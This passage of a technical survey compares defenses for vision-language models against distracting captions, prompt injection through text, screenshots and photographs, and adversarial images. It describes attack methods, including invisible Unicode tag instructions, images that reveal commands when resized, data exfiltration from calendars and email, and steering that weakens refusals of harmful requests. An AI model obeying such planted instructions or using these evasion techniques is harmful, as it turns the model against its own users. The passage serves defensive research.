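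The third, contrastive decoding, runs the model once with both inputs and once with only the caption, then amplifies whatever the image contributed:

new score = score with both + μ × (score with both − score with caption only)

Suppose the right option scores 2.0 with both inputs and 0.5 with the caption alone, while a wrong option scores 2.3 and 2.0. At μ = 1, the right option rises to 3.5 and the wrong one only to 2.6, so the answer changes. The method makes this adjustment only when the model is unsure.

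The table shows distraction rates in percent, averaged over the seven models. The last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four general benchmarks of questions about images.

| Method | Generated questions | Human-written captions | Harder benchmark questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 27.4 | 2.6 | – |
| Instruction | 8.3 | 29.9 | 2.9 | +0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.0 | 31.8 | 4.7 | −1.5 |
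| Contrastive decoding | 5.3 | 22.9 | 2.6 | +0.3 |
| Robustness vector, w = 0.5 | 3.7 | 13.6 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

The robustness vector reduced distraction in every model on all three sets. Its effect on general ability ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Accuracy with both inputs present rose by 4.4 points on the generated questions and 4.7 on those with human-written captions, but by only 0.6 on the harder questions, where distraction was already rare.

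On those harder questions, the vector also made some models easier to distract with an irrelevant image. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, distraction by captions fell about 0.9 points, or 39%, from a base of 2.4%, but distraction by images rose 2.4 points from a base of 3.0%. The vector therefore hurt this model more on text questions than it helped on image questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better, as distraction by captions fell about 0.6 points and distraction by images rose only 0.3 points.

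### Why the activation edits failed

Zhou and colleagues also tried three edits to the residual stream in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Each edit changed only the last token's vector at one layer. They first tested the edits only on questions where the caption had already caused an error.

The first edit used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most associated with distraction and subtracted them. Removing 20 features corrected 2.8% of the errors in the Qwen model, compared with 1.9% for random features. In the LLaVA model, the figures were 10.2% and 10.8%. The second edit trained a linear probe to separate distracted questions from the rest and projected out its direction. This corrected 3.7% of the Qwen model's errors, while removing a random direction corrected 4.7%.

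The third edit replaced the vector with the one the model had computed for the same question without the caption. This corrected 93.5% of the Qwen model's errors, compared with 24.3% when the replacement came from a different question. An edit at this layer can restore the right answer, but it seems to need information about the particular question, which no shared direction supplied. These edits changed only the last token. Steinberg and Gal removed text-reading directions from every token, and a similarly broad edit might reduce distraction more.

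The successful edit relies on an input filter, because the replacement vector comes from a run with the caption deleted, and it has the same drawback as a filter. When the researchers applied it to every generated question, it removed 100% of the distraction in the Qwen model but lowered accuracy on text questions by 44 points. In the LLaVA model, it removed 85% of the distraction and lowered that accuracy by 70 points. When they instead trained a probe to predict which questions needed the edit and applied it only to those, it removed just 2–22% of the distraction. Intervening inside the model did not remove the main obstacle, which is knowing when the caption is irrelevant.

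### Shifting a preference without gaining robustness

In MoGround, only one of the two inputs contains the answer. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, studied inputs that compete to provide it. They gave 13 models two passages that supported different answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They measured how often a model gave the image's answer, I, and the text's answer, T, counting only cases where it gave the same answer three times. From these they calculated

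G = 100 × (I − T)/(I + T)

A model that follows the image 60% of the time and the text 20% of the time has a G of 50. A G of zero means it follows both equally often. The order of the inputs had a large effect on G. On questions from the ConflictQA dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a G of −69 when the image came first and +74 when the text came first, so it usually followed whichever came last. The preferred input changed with the order in 8 of the 13 models.

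To steer this model toward text, Lee and colleagues took its average activation when it followed the text and subtracted its average activation when it followed the image. They did this separately for each order, then added the resulting direction at four layers while the model generated its answer. The table shows G on held-out questions.

| Steering strength | Image first | Text first | Difference between orders |
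|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −38.6 | 77.8 | 116.4 |
| 1 | −45.1 | 80.6 | 125.7 |
| 3 | −70.2 | 65.0 | 135.2 |
| 5 | −87.0 | 60.0 | 147.0 |

Steering made the model follow the image less often overall, but it did not make the model more robust, since the answer depended even more on the order of the inputs. This is hard to avoid if steering shifts the model's preference for the image by the same amount in either order. Suppose that preference is +3 when the text comes first and −1 when the image comes first. Subtracting 2 from both gives +1 and −3, so one imbalance shrinks and the other grows. Because the two preferences have opposite signs, no constant shift brings both closer to zero.

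A shift in preference can still help if the defender knows which input to trust. In the steering test, the text supported the correct answer, so following it more often should have improved accuracy even where G moved further from zero.

Lee and colleagues favor fine-tuning on conflicting evidence, which reduced G from 73.8 to 52.0 with the text first but only moved it from −69.0 to −67.1 with the image first. In their own results for the same model, a prompt asking it to consider both inputs worked better, bringing G to 45.7 with the text first and −17.5 with the image first. But the prompt didn't help every model. It raised GPT-5.4's G from 1.8 to 71.3 with the image first.

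Changes to the input can also shift the preference. Lee and colleagues compared how readily Qwen2.5-VL followed the same passage as text and as an image. When they resized and divided the images the way LLaVA does, G went from +9.7 to −37.2, with no change to the weights or activations. A filter that resizes images could therefore change which input a model follows more readily, even if it removes nothing malicious.

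### Side effects of steering

Other studies have measured how much a language model's responses get worse when it is steered to mention a concept or adopt a style. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, on two Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion makes the overall score 0.

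Prompting averaged 0.89, LoRA fine-tuning 0.62, and the best steering method, which learns its direction through training, 0.54. Steering along the difference between two groups' mean activations averaged 0.24, and steering with sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.17. Stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction with every steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance by choosing features better, so the earlier score of 0.17 was partly due to poor feature selection.

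Prompting succeeded here but failed on distracting captions, where the task is harder. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but to ignore a caption only when it is irrelevant, the model must judge the caption's relevance to every question.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest broad comparison, covers 23 methods and also measures knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. Every activation steering method that produced more of the target concept than prompting also had greater side effects overall. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the strongest method raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. For most methods, relevance fell more when the user's prompt was not in English, although the steering usually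 still worked.

Side effects can also reach behaviors that seem unrelated. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviors and scored 67 behaviors in the responses. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect. The effects were not always symmetric. Steering toward thoroughness made one model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

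### Steering can weaken refusals

For a defender, the most serious side effect is that a steered model may comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This matters for defenses such as ASTRA, which steers vision-language models away from the effects of attacked images.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to the activations of several open models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. Across 1,000 directions, Llama3-8B complied 17% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. Directions for harmless concepts had a similar effect. The first version of the paper reports that random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt, while the abstract of the conference version gives 1–13%. Both versions report an increase, but its size is uncertain.

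Ong and colleagues found that steering in random directions changed their scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. This is compatible with Korznikov and colleagues' result, since random steering may have little effect on ordinary responses and still sometimes make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Korznikov and colleagues looked for settings in which refusals were vulnerable, while Ong and colleagues kept the steering weak enough to leave the text intact and averaged over many kinds of prompt.

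Researchers disagree about how to predict whether a steering vector will make a model less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, across six models, the loss of safety was related to how much the vector overlapped with the direction for refusal, and that removing the overlapping part reduced the loss. But Ong and colleagues found that greater overlap was not associated with a larger effect on refusals, so low overlap does not prove that a vector is safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that searches for the harmful component directly. In its tests, even a vector for shortening responses made attacks more successful, and removing one component restored safety with little loss of the intended effect. A defender who uses such a correction still has to test refusals on the steered model.

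### How many directions a behavior occupies

These corrections assume that a single direction accounts for most of the damage to refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions refusal itself needs. They count a behavior as needing t directions if control improves as directions are added, up to t, and then levels off. Control means that adding the directions produces the behavior and projecting them out suppresses it, while the responses stay coherent.

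One study compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one, two, three and five directions. When a model refused a harmful request because of its safety training, one direction was enough, and more added little. Several different directions worked about equally well, so the one a defender finds may not be the only one that works.

When the models refused harmless requests because they had been instructed to refuse everything, projecting out even five directions barely reduced the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the behavior but also made many responses incoherent. Projecting out the directions for safety refusals also had little effect on these refusals, although the two kinds can be worded almost identically.

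Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers found the directions. For safety refusals, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, which captures what triggers a refusal. For general refusals, they compared refusing and helpful responses to the same request, which captures how a refusal reads and may be less useful for preventing one. Finding both sets of directions the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the behavior itself.

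## Filtering instructions out of documents, screenshots and text

An assistant has to read an email to summarize it, so a defender can't protect it by removing all the text, as blurring did for CLIP. The defender can delete only the characters or sentences that seem to carry planted instructions, or let the model read everything and reduce its tendency to follow those instructions. Only filters for exactly defined characters offer complete protection. Filters that assess content have brought attack success close to zero in some tests, but they work far less well against new attacks. In the one direct comparison with a filter, reducing the model's tendency to follow planted instructions from inside the model worked about as well on images and took a few milliseconds instead of 13 seconds.

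### Characters that people can't see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of 128 tag characters, numbered from E0000 to E007F in hexadecimal. Most correspond to an ordinary character whose number is E0000 lower. Capital H is 0048, so its tag counterpart is E0048. Most software displays nothing for a tag character, but some language models can decode a sentence written in them. An email can therefore look harmless to its recipient and still contain an instruction for the recipient's assistant.

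In September 2025, the security company FireTail reported that Google's Gemini read text hidden this way in calendar invitations. Google declined to change Gemini, saying the method was useful only for social engineering. Amazon Web Services, by contrast, published guidance for its customers on stripping the characters. The same characters can also carry data out of a system. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could be made to hide private data in a link it displayed. Microsoft later fixed the flaw. A defender should therefore strip these characters from a model's output as well as its input.

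The filter deletes every tag character (U+E0000 to U+E007F), so no wording can get one through, whereas LEACE's guarantee holds only for averages over a dataset. As a minor side effect, the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags, because they use tag characters.

The filter must run after any step that decodes the text, because a web page can contain a tag character written as ordinary-looking code that becomes invisible only when decoded. Some programming languages, such as Java, store each tag character as two halves. Deleting one tag character can join two stray halves into another, so the filter must repeat until the text stops changing.

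Other invisible characters are harder to remove because people need some of them. Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, and many emojis depend on the zero-width joiner. Removing invisible characters also can't catch an instruction written in visible, plain English.

### Deleting instructions from text

A filter for visible instructions has to decide which sentences to delete. An email titled "TODOs for the week" is mostly commands, and a user who asks for a summary wants them included. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a filter that did not receive the user's request. It stopped every attack in their agent test by discarding anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless instructions.

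Their final version, DataFilter, is a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the request and the untrusted text, then copies out the text without the planted instructions. The researchers trained it on 19,000 ordinary requests with accompanying text. Each text appeared once unchanged, to teach the filter to copy, and three times with another example's request planted in it.

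DataFilter was tested on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in which an agent uses tools for email, banking, travel and similar work. The table shows results in percent for GPT-4o, an older model, when the planted text was written to look like an important message.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 81.4 | 46.7 |
| DataSentinel | 36.7 | 36.6 | 45.1 |
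| Sandwich | 21.8 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| PromptArmor | 2.5 | 72.2 | 67.1 |
| DataFilter | 0.2 | 79.4 | 72.5 |

DataSentinel detects and rejects suspicious inputs, but its many false alarms stopped the agent from completing ordinary tasks. The sandwich defense repeats the user's request after each tool's output. PromptArmor uses another language model to find the injection, then deletes the matching text. DataFilter retained 98% of utility, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds about half a second per task.

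DataFilter did worse on attacks from another group. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested it on three newer models with three attack templates found by an automated search. The attacks succeeded 71–88% of the time without a defense and 12.5–32.1% of the time with DataFilter, which also lowered utility from 96–99% to 87–88%. In Wang and colleagues' test against an adaptive attacker, 83% of attacks succeeded. Some of the successful injections posed as a necessary step in the user's task. These are hard to filter because DataFilter uses the task to decide what to keep.

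Another weakness is that DataFilter is itself a language model, so an attacker can address instructions to it. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a small classifier that cannot follow instructions and only labels whether each token is part of an instruction to an AI. The filter deletes the tokens labeled as instructions, whatever the user has asked for. With the better of two versions, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 5.0% to 0.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 77.3% of tasks, up from 69.1%, and Claude completed 84.5%, down from 88.7%. There is no obvious reason why deleting text would help GPT-4o that much, so differences of several points on these 97 tasks may be due to chance. The filter would also damage documents about instructing AI models, such as a guide to writing prompts.

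### Blurring risky words in photographs

A filter for photographs has to find the text in an image before it can check it for instructions. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter for smart glasses, whose users may ask which way the exit is or whether it is safe to walk ahead. A text detector, EasyOCR, finds each piece of writing in the camera image. A language model then scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and the filter blurs any that score above 0.7. The filter should leave an exit sign readable but blur a note that instructs the model to give the opposite direction.

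The researchers printed instructions on paper, placed them in real rooms and photographed them with Meta smart glasses. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over 12 models from their results, and the highest rate that remained in any single model.

| Aim of the planted text | Before | After | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from describing the scene | 33.6 | 3.5 | 15.3 |
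| Give the wrong exit direction | 37.2 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Hide a hazard such as stairs | 49.3 | 8.0 | 23.0 |
| Describe a person negatively | 25.0 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| Describe an event negatively | 12.1 | 2.2 | 15.3 |
| Produce offensive words | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The filter removed most of the attacks, but Claude Sonnet 4 still missed the hazard in 23% of cases, and a single wrong answer about stairs could injure a blind user. The rates for individual models are imprecise. Nearly all are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from about 26 photographs.

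Li and colleagues expect selective blurring to preserve most of the model's usefulness, but they give no accuracy figures for photographs without planted text. Their results therefore don't show how often the filter blurs a genuine warning such as "Do not enter", which is also an instruction.

They also tried a defense inside the image encoders of two models. It compares the visual tokens of the original and filtered photographs, and pulls any that differ unusually back toward the filtered version. On exit directions, it lowered attack success from 34.6% to 7.6% in Llama-3.2-11B and from 3.8% to 0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The filter alone produced the same figures, so the internal step added no measurable protection. The internal step also can't correct for text that the filter misses, because it uses the filter's output as its reference.

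### Transcribing the image first

Another approach is to have a separate model transcribe the text in an image and leave out any planted instructions. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested this against an attack in which words at the top of a document image are meant to make an agent call a tool the user never asked for. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the attacker's intended tool with exactly the intended arguments. The researchers had optimized the wording separately for each of 100 documents and each model, using up to 1,600 queries to the undefended model. The table shows attack success in percent.

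| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Instruction to treat the image as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Filtered transcript | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| Filtered transcript and warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Unfiltered transcript marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

In all three transcript defenses, the agent still received the original image with the planted words in it. The defenses filtered only the transcript they had created, which probably explains why filtering helped so little.

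The unfiltered transcript worked better than the filtered one in all three models, even though it repeated the planted instruction. This is probably because it had a warning before and after it that the text was untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions inside it. Adding a warning to the filtered transcript also reduced attack success in every model. Most of the benefit in Claude and Gemini therefore seems to come from warning the model not to follow instructions in the text, rather than from deleting them.

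These figures are optimistic because Chen and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to any of the defenses. They also did not report whether the defended agents still answered users' questions correctly.

A defender could withhold the image and give the model only a transcript, but if the transcription step fails to catch an injection, converting it to text can make it much more effective. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted commands in documents that asked Qwen3-VL-8B to add a marker to its answer or put the answer in a certain format. The model obeyed 1.1% of the commands in page images, 41.8% in transcripts of the same pages, and 71.0% in the original text.

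### Turning text into pixels

A filter can also use this difference in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues convert every untrusted document into an image of its text before the model receives it, without deleting anything, and leave the user's request as text. The method relies on developers training models to follow instructions mostly with text, which makes the models less likely to obey a command in an image.

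On the three templates used to test DataFilter, this reduced attack success to 3.6% in every model and kept utility at 99–100%. Against a pooled set of attacks from two automated methods and human experts, attack success fell from 97.6% to 9.5% in Claude Haiku 4.5 but only from 100% to 97.8% in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Liu and colleagues examined which commands survive the conversion, using 191 documents with questions. They measured answer quality by how many words each answer shared with a reference answer. The table shows how often each model obeyed a command to add a marker to its answer or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The last two columns give utility retention on clean documents, for the original questions and then for questions that require combining two passages. All figures are percentages.

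| Model | Add, text | Add, image | Replace, text | Replace, image | Retention, original | Retention, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 | 98.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 | 99.4 | 89.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 101.6 | 102.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 100.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 101.0 |
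| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 96.9 |

With the filter, Qwen still obeyed 78% of the commands to replace the answer, and it lost more than a third of its score when it had to combine passages. A defender who tested Qwen only with the first command and the original questions would miss both problems and conclude that the filter is nearly perfect.

The protection also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. With the commands on a separate page, Liu and colleagues tried up to eight prepared wordings per document. For commands to add text, the gap between the success rates of text and image attacks on Qwen shrank from 37 percentage points with one wording to 3 with eight. GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images than through text.

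Some tasks require exact copying, which is harder from images than from text. In software repair, for example, an edit fails if the agent misreads one character of the code it is meant to replace. When Zhang and colleagues converted all tool outputs to images for agents repairing software, Kimi-K2.6 still solved 65% of the problems, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%.

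The protection may also weaken as developers train models to act on what they see on a screen. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13–19 points. The method does not protect against instructions planted in screenshots and scanned documents, because those instructions are already in an image.

### When degraded text stops working

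A filter that can't tell which words are malicious could make all small or faint writing harder to read. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how degraded text must be before models stop acting on it. They put 1,000 harmful requests into images and told four models to follow the instructions in each image. The table shows how often the models complied, in percent. The blurred text was 20 pixels high, in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

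| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel text | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| 8-pixel text | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10-pixel text | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20-pixel text, no blur | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Moderate blur (2 pixels) | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Heavy blur (5 pixels) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

Compliance rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and changed little after that. Moderate blur had almost no effect, and even under heavy blur Mistral and Qwen still complied with about a quarter of the requests. These requests did not compete with a different task from the user, and some failures were refusals, so the figures are better evidence of whether the models could read the text than of how often prompt injection would succeed.

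Models differ in a similar way on prompt injections. In Chen and colleagues' tests, shrinking the planted text to 8 pixels reduced attack success from 47% to 5% in GPT-5.5 and to 7% in Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 76% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A setting that protects one model may therefore do little for another.

The filter also degrades text that the user needs. When Liu and colleagues used their coarsest page images, Qwen's score on clean questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2. They found that larger type and higher resolution both made the model more likely to obey planted commands, so settings that help the model read a document can also make attacks more effective.

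### When the filter and the model receive different images

A filter can judge an image correctly and still fail if the model receives a different version of it. Many AI systems automatically shrink large images before giving them to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits made images that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions when shrunk. The attack worked on several products, including Google's command-line tool for Gemini. In one demonstration, an AI agent sent a user's calendar data to the researchers.

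This is possible because a small share of an image's pixels can determine how it looks when shrunk. The simplest way to reduce an image to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and discard the other 15. Someone who controls the kept pixels, about 6% of the total, controls the whole smaller image. Common resizing methods blend neighboring pixels instead, but still give some much more weight than others.

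The filter has to check the exact pixels that enter the image encoder, so it has to sit after the last resizing step. For Gemma 3, it would check the image after it has been resized to 896 by 896 pixels. A customer of a closed model can't place a filter inside the provider's system, but can shrink the image to a size that the provider leaves unchanged, filter that copy and send it. Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image that the model will receive.

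Similar mismatches can occur without resizing. The text detector in a masking filter may miss handwriting that the model can read. DataFilter filters each field of structured data separately, so it could miss an instruction that makes sense only when the model reads several fields together. Suppression inside the model avoids this problem because it acts on activations the model computed from its actual input.

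### Suppressing obedience while the model keeps reading

A defense of this kind is possible only if reading a command and obeying it are at least partly separate inside the model. Liu and colleagues found good evidence that they are. In their tests, page images contained commands to add a marker. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed these commands correctly 91% of the time when asked to, but obeyed only 38% of them when asked an ordinary question about the same documents.

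The most direct way to suppress a command would be to find its tokens and stop the rest of the model from attending to them. Liu and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 36 layers. When the commands were in text, the share that the model carried out exactly fell from 91% to 0% for commands to add a marker and from 83% to 0% for commands to change the format. When the commands were in images, the shares fell only from 53% to 47% and from 79% to 76%. The image encoder had already spread the command to tokens elsewhere on the page, so the model stopped obeying only when the researchers blocked the entire page. A filter that erases the words before the image is encoded avoids this problem.

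In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) steer the model at the point that determines whose instruction it follows, so their defense doesn't need to find the planted instruction. They trained a linear probe to distinguish responses that followed the user from responses that followed the planted instruction, using activations from each response's last token. The probe was almost 100% accurate in most layers. They then trained further probes on directions perpendicular to the first, and at least two of the three probes exceeded 95% accuracy for images, video and audio.

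Having several usable directions matters because some of them also carry information that the model needs. Lu and colleagues searched for the combination that made correct answers to the user's question most likely under attack. They steer the first token of the response with a fixed strength, then adjust the strength for each later token. If w and b are the weights and bias of a probe along the chosen direction, and a is the activation, the adjustment is

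α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ)/‖w‖²)

a' = a − αw

A positive probe score, w·a + b, indicates that the model is following the planted instruction rather than the user's, and τ is a safety margin. Suppose the score is 8, τ is 2 and ‖w‖² is 25. Then α = 10/25 = 0.4, and the new score is 8 − 0.4 × 25 = −2, which is below zero by exactly the margin. If the score is already −3, α is zero and the activation does not change.

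Two other probes limit the effects of steering. The first checks the early layers for a planted instruction, and the defense steers only if this probe detects one. The second checks the end of the response and replaces the response with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the attacker's instruction.

Lu and colleagues compared ARGUS with an input filter that uses an image- or video-editing model to remove the planted instruction. They used Qwen2-VL-7B for images and video and Kimi-Audio-7B for audio, for which they had no suitable editing model. The accuracy and obedience figures are percentages.

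| Input | Defense | Correct answers, attacked | Correct answers, clean | Planted instruction carried out | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 30.9 | 49.6 | 25.1 | – |
| Image | Editing filter | 48.5 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 12.9 s |
| Image | ARGUS | 46.3 | 49.6 | 0.1 | 3 ms |
| Video | None | 25.4 | 37.6 | 28.2 | – |
| Video | Editing filter | 32.5 | 32.9 | 1.5 | 574 s |
| Video | ARGUS | 37.8 | 37.6 | 0.1 | 6 ms |
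| Audio | None | 45.6 | 65.7 | 12.6 | – |
| Audio | ARGUS | 58.0 | 65.7 | 0.0 | 4 ms |

On images, the filter was slightly better than ARGUS in both safety and accuracy under attack, but it took about 4,000 times as long. On video, ARGUS was better on every measure, partly because editing the video damaged content that the model needed. A filter that only detects and masks text would be much faster than an editing model, so the difference in time is weak evidence about filters in general.

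Steering provided most of the protection, but without the final check, the model still carried out 4.3% of the instructions planted in images, compared with 0.1% with the full defense.

The test was also fairly easy. In the images, the planted text was always in a separate white block beside the picture, and every test instruction asked the model to print random strings. The wording differed from the training examples, so the results are some evidence that ARGUS generalizes, but Lu and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade its probes.

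ARGUS also did not test whether the defended model could transcribe or summarize the planted text. The model's high accuracy under attack shows that it could still use the rest of the input, but not that it could report the instruction it was ignoring. An email assistant needs to report such instructions, and to follow instructions in a document when the user asks it to, for example when filling in a form. Liu and colleagues found that models obeyed commands in images much more often when the user permitted it. A useful defense would have to preserve that difference, and ARGUS has not been tested on it.

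## Cleaning perturbed images versus removing anomalous directions inside the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can plant an instruction without legible text by changing an image's pixels slightly so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose. A text detector can't catch this because there are no words to find. A defender can redraw every image with a filter, or look inside the model for activity that clean images rarely produce and remove it. In the main comparison, the filter stopped every attack but left some models barely able to read documents, while the internal method stopped nearly every attack with little loss in performance. Much of that advantage probably comes from intervening only when an answer looks suspicious, which a filter could do too.

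### What the attacks force a model to write

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation by the most it can change any color value, on a scale of 0 to 255. At 16/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116. Changes of this size are hard to see, while changes of 64/255 look like noise.

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collected four kinds of attack. ImgHijack makes the model output a fixed sentence, such as an invitation to download a file, or an email command that contains the user's question. VMA makes the model output a text specific to one question, such as a caption for a different picture, a false refusal or a string of random characters. Self-interpreting images add spam or a malicious link to an otherwise helpful answer, and tool-call injection adds a command, for example to delete all the user's emails. Without a defense, these attacks succeeded 86–90% of the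 time on average, depending on the model.

Most of these answers are not harmful in themselves. ECSO, a defense in which the model checks its answer for harm and writes a new one only if it finds any, left average attack success at 73–90%.

### Adding noise and redrawing the image

The filter is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* to protect image classifiers. It relies on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure mixes noise into the image it receives, then has the diffusion model remove it. The noisy image is

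x' = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where x is the original, ε is random noise and α is the share of the signal's variance that survives. For photographs from ImageNet, Nie and colleagues stopped 15% of the way from a clean image to pure noise. With a standard noise schedule, √α is then about 0.89 and √(1 − α) about 0.46. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, an attack of size 16/255 changes each value by at most 0.13, which shrinks to 0.11 after the multiplication. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.46, about four times as much, so it drowns out the attack. The diffusion model then fills in details that are typical of natural images, which the attacker's pattern is not.

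Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never makes the distributions of clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. But noise also removes image content, so the defender has to choose how much to add. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, increasing the noising time from 0.075 to 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 77.4% to 81.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%.

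The noise damages fine print because the strokes of small letters are about as small as the details it is meant to destroy. The diffusion model can redraw a plausible patch of fur without changing the answer to most questions, but it may replace a digit with a different, equally plausible one. Low resolution can make this worse. The diffusion model that Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet produces images of 256 by 256 pixels, so a page with 50 lines of text would have about five pixels per line, too few for most models to read even before any noise is added.

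*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of Qwen2-VL changing its answer after DiffPure purified an image. Asked for the total price of two bottles of wine in a picture, the model correctly answered $249.98 from the original, but answered $233.98 from the purified version. Asked what to draw in the fourth step of a drawing guide, it answered "a nose" from the original and "a picture" from the purified version.

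*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu et al., 2025) presents DiffCAP, a purifier that chooses the amount of noise for each image. It adds noise in small steps and computes the image encoder's output after each one. When two consecutive outputs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops and removes the noise. On clean images from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, LLaVA answered 37.1% of questions correctly without a defense, 20.9% with DiffPure and 28.3% with DiffCAP. Utility retention was therefore 56% with DiffPure and 76% with DiffCAP, so choosing the noise more carefully reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. DiffCAP also halved the purification time, from about 2.3 to 1.1 seconds per image.

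### Masking the most influential image tokens

Zhang and colleagues moved the defense inside the model. They found that zeroing a short run of image tokens in an attacked image usually made no difference, but for a few runs it stopped the attack. Their method, gradient-guided token masking (GTM), finds such tokens and zeroes them before the language model processes them.

The obvious way to find them is to measure how much each token affects the probability of the first word of the answer. This fails when the forced answer begins with the same word as an honest one, such as "I". GTM instead uses h₁, the language model's last internal vector before it produces the first word, and gives image token e_j the score

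s_j = ‖∇_{e_j} ‖h₁‖‖

GTM scores each token by how strongly the length of h₁ responds to small changes in it, then masks the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that this ranking approximates the one obtained from the whole forced answer, but the proof assumes that the internal direction driving the rest of the answer is nearly parallel to h₁. In their measurements, masking was much less effective when the forced answer began with the same word as the honest one. In that case 24.6% of attacks survived, compared with 0.9% when the first words differed. The method based on the first word's probability did somewhat worse in the same-word case, with 30.9% surviving.

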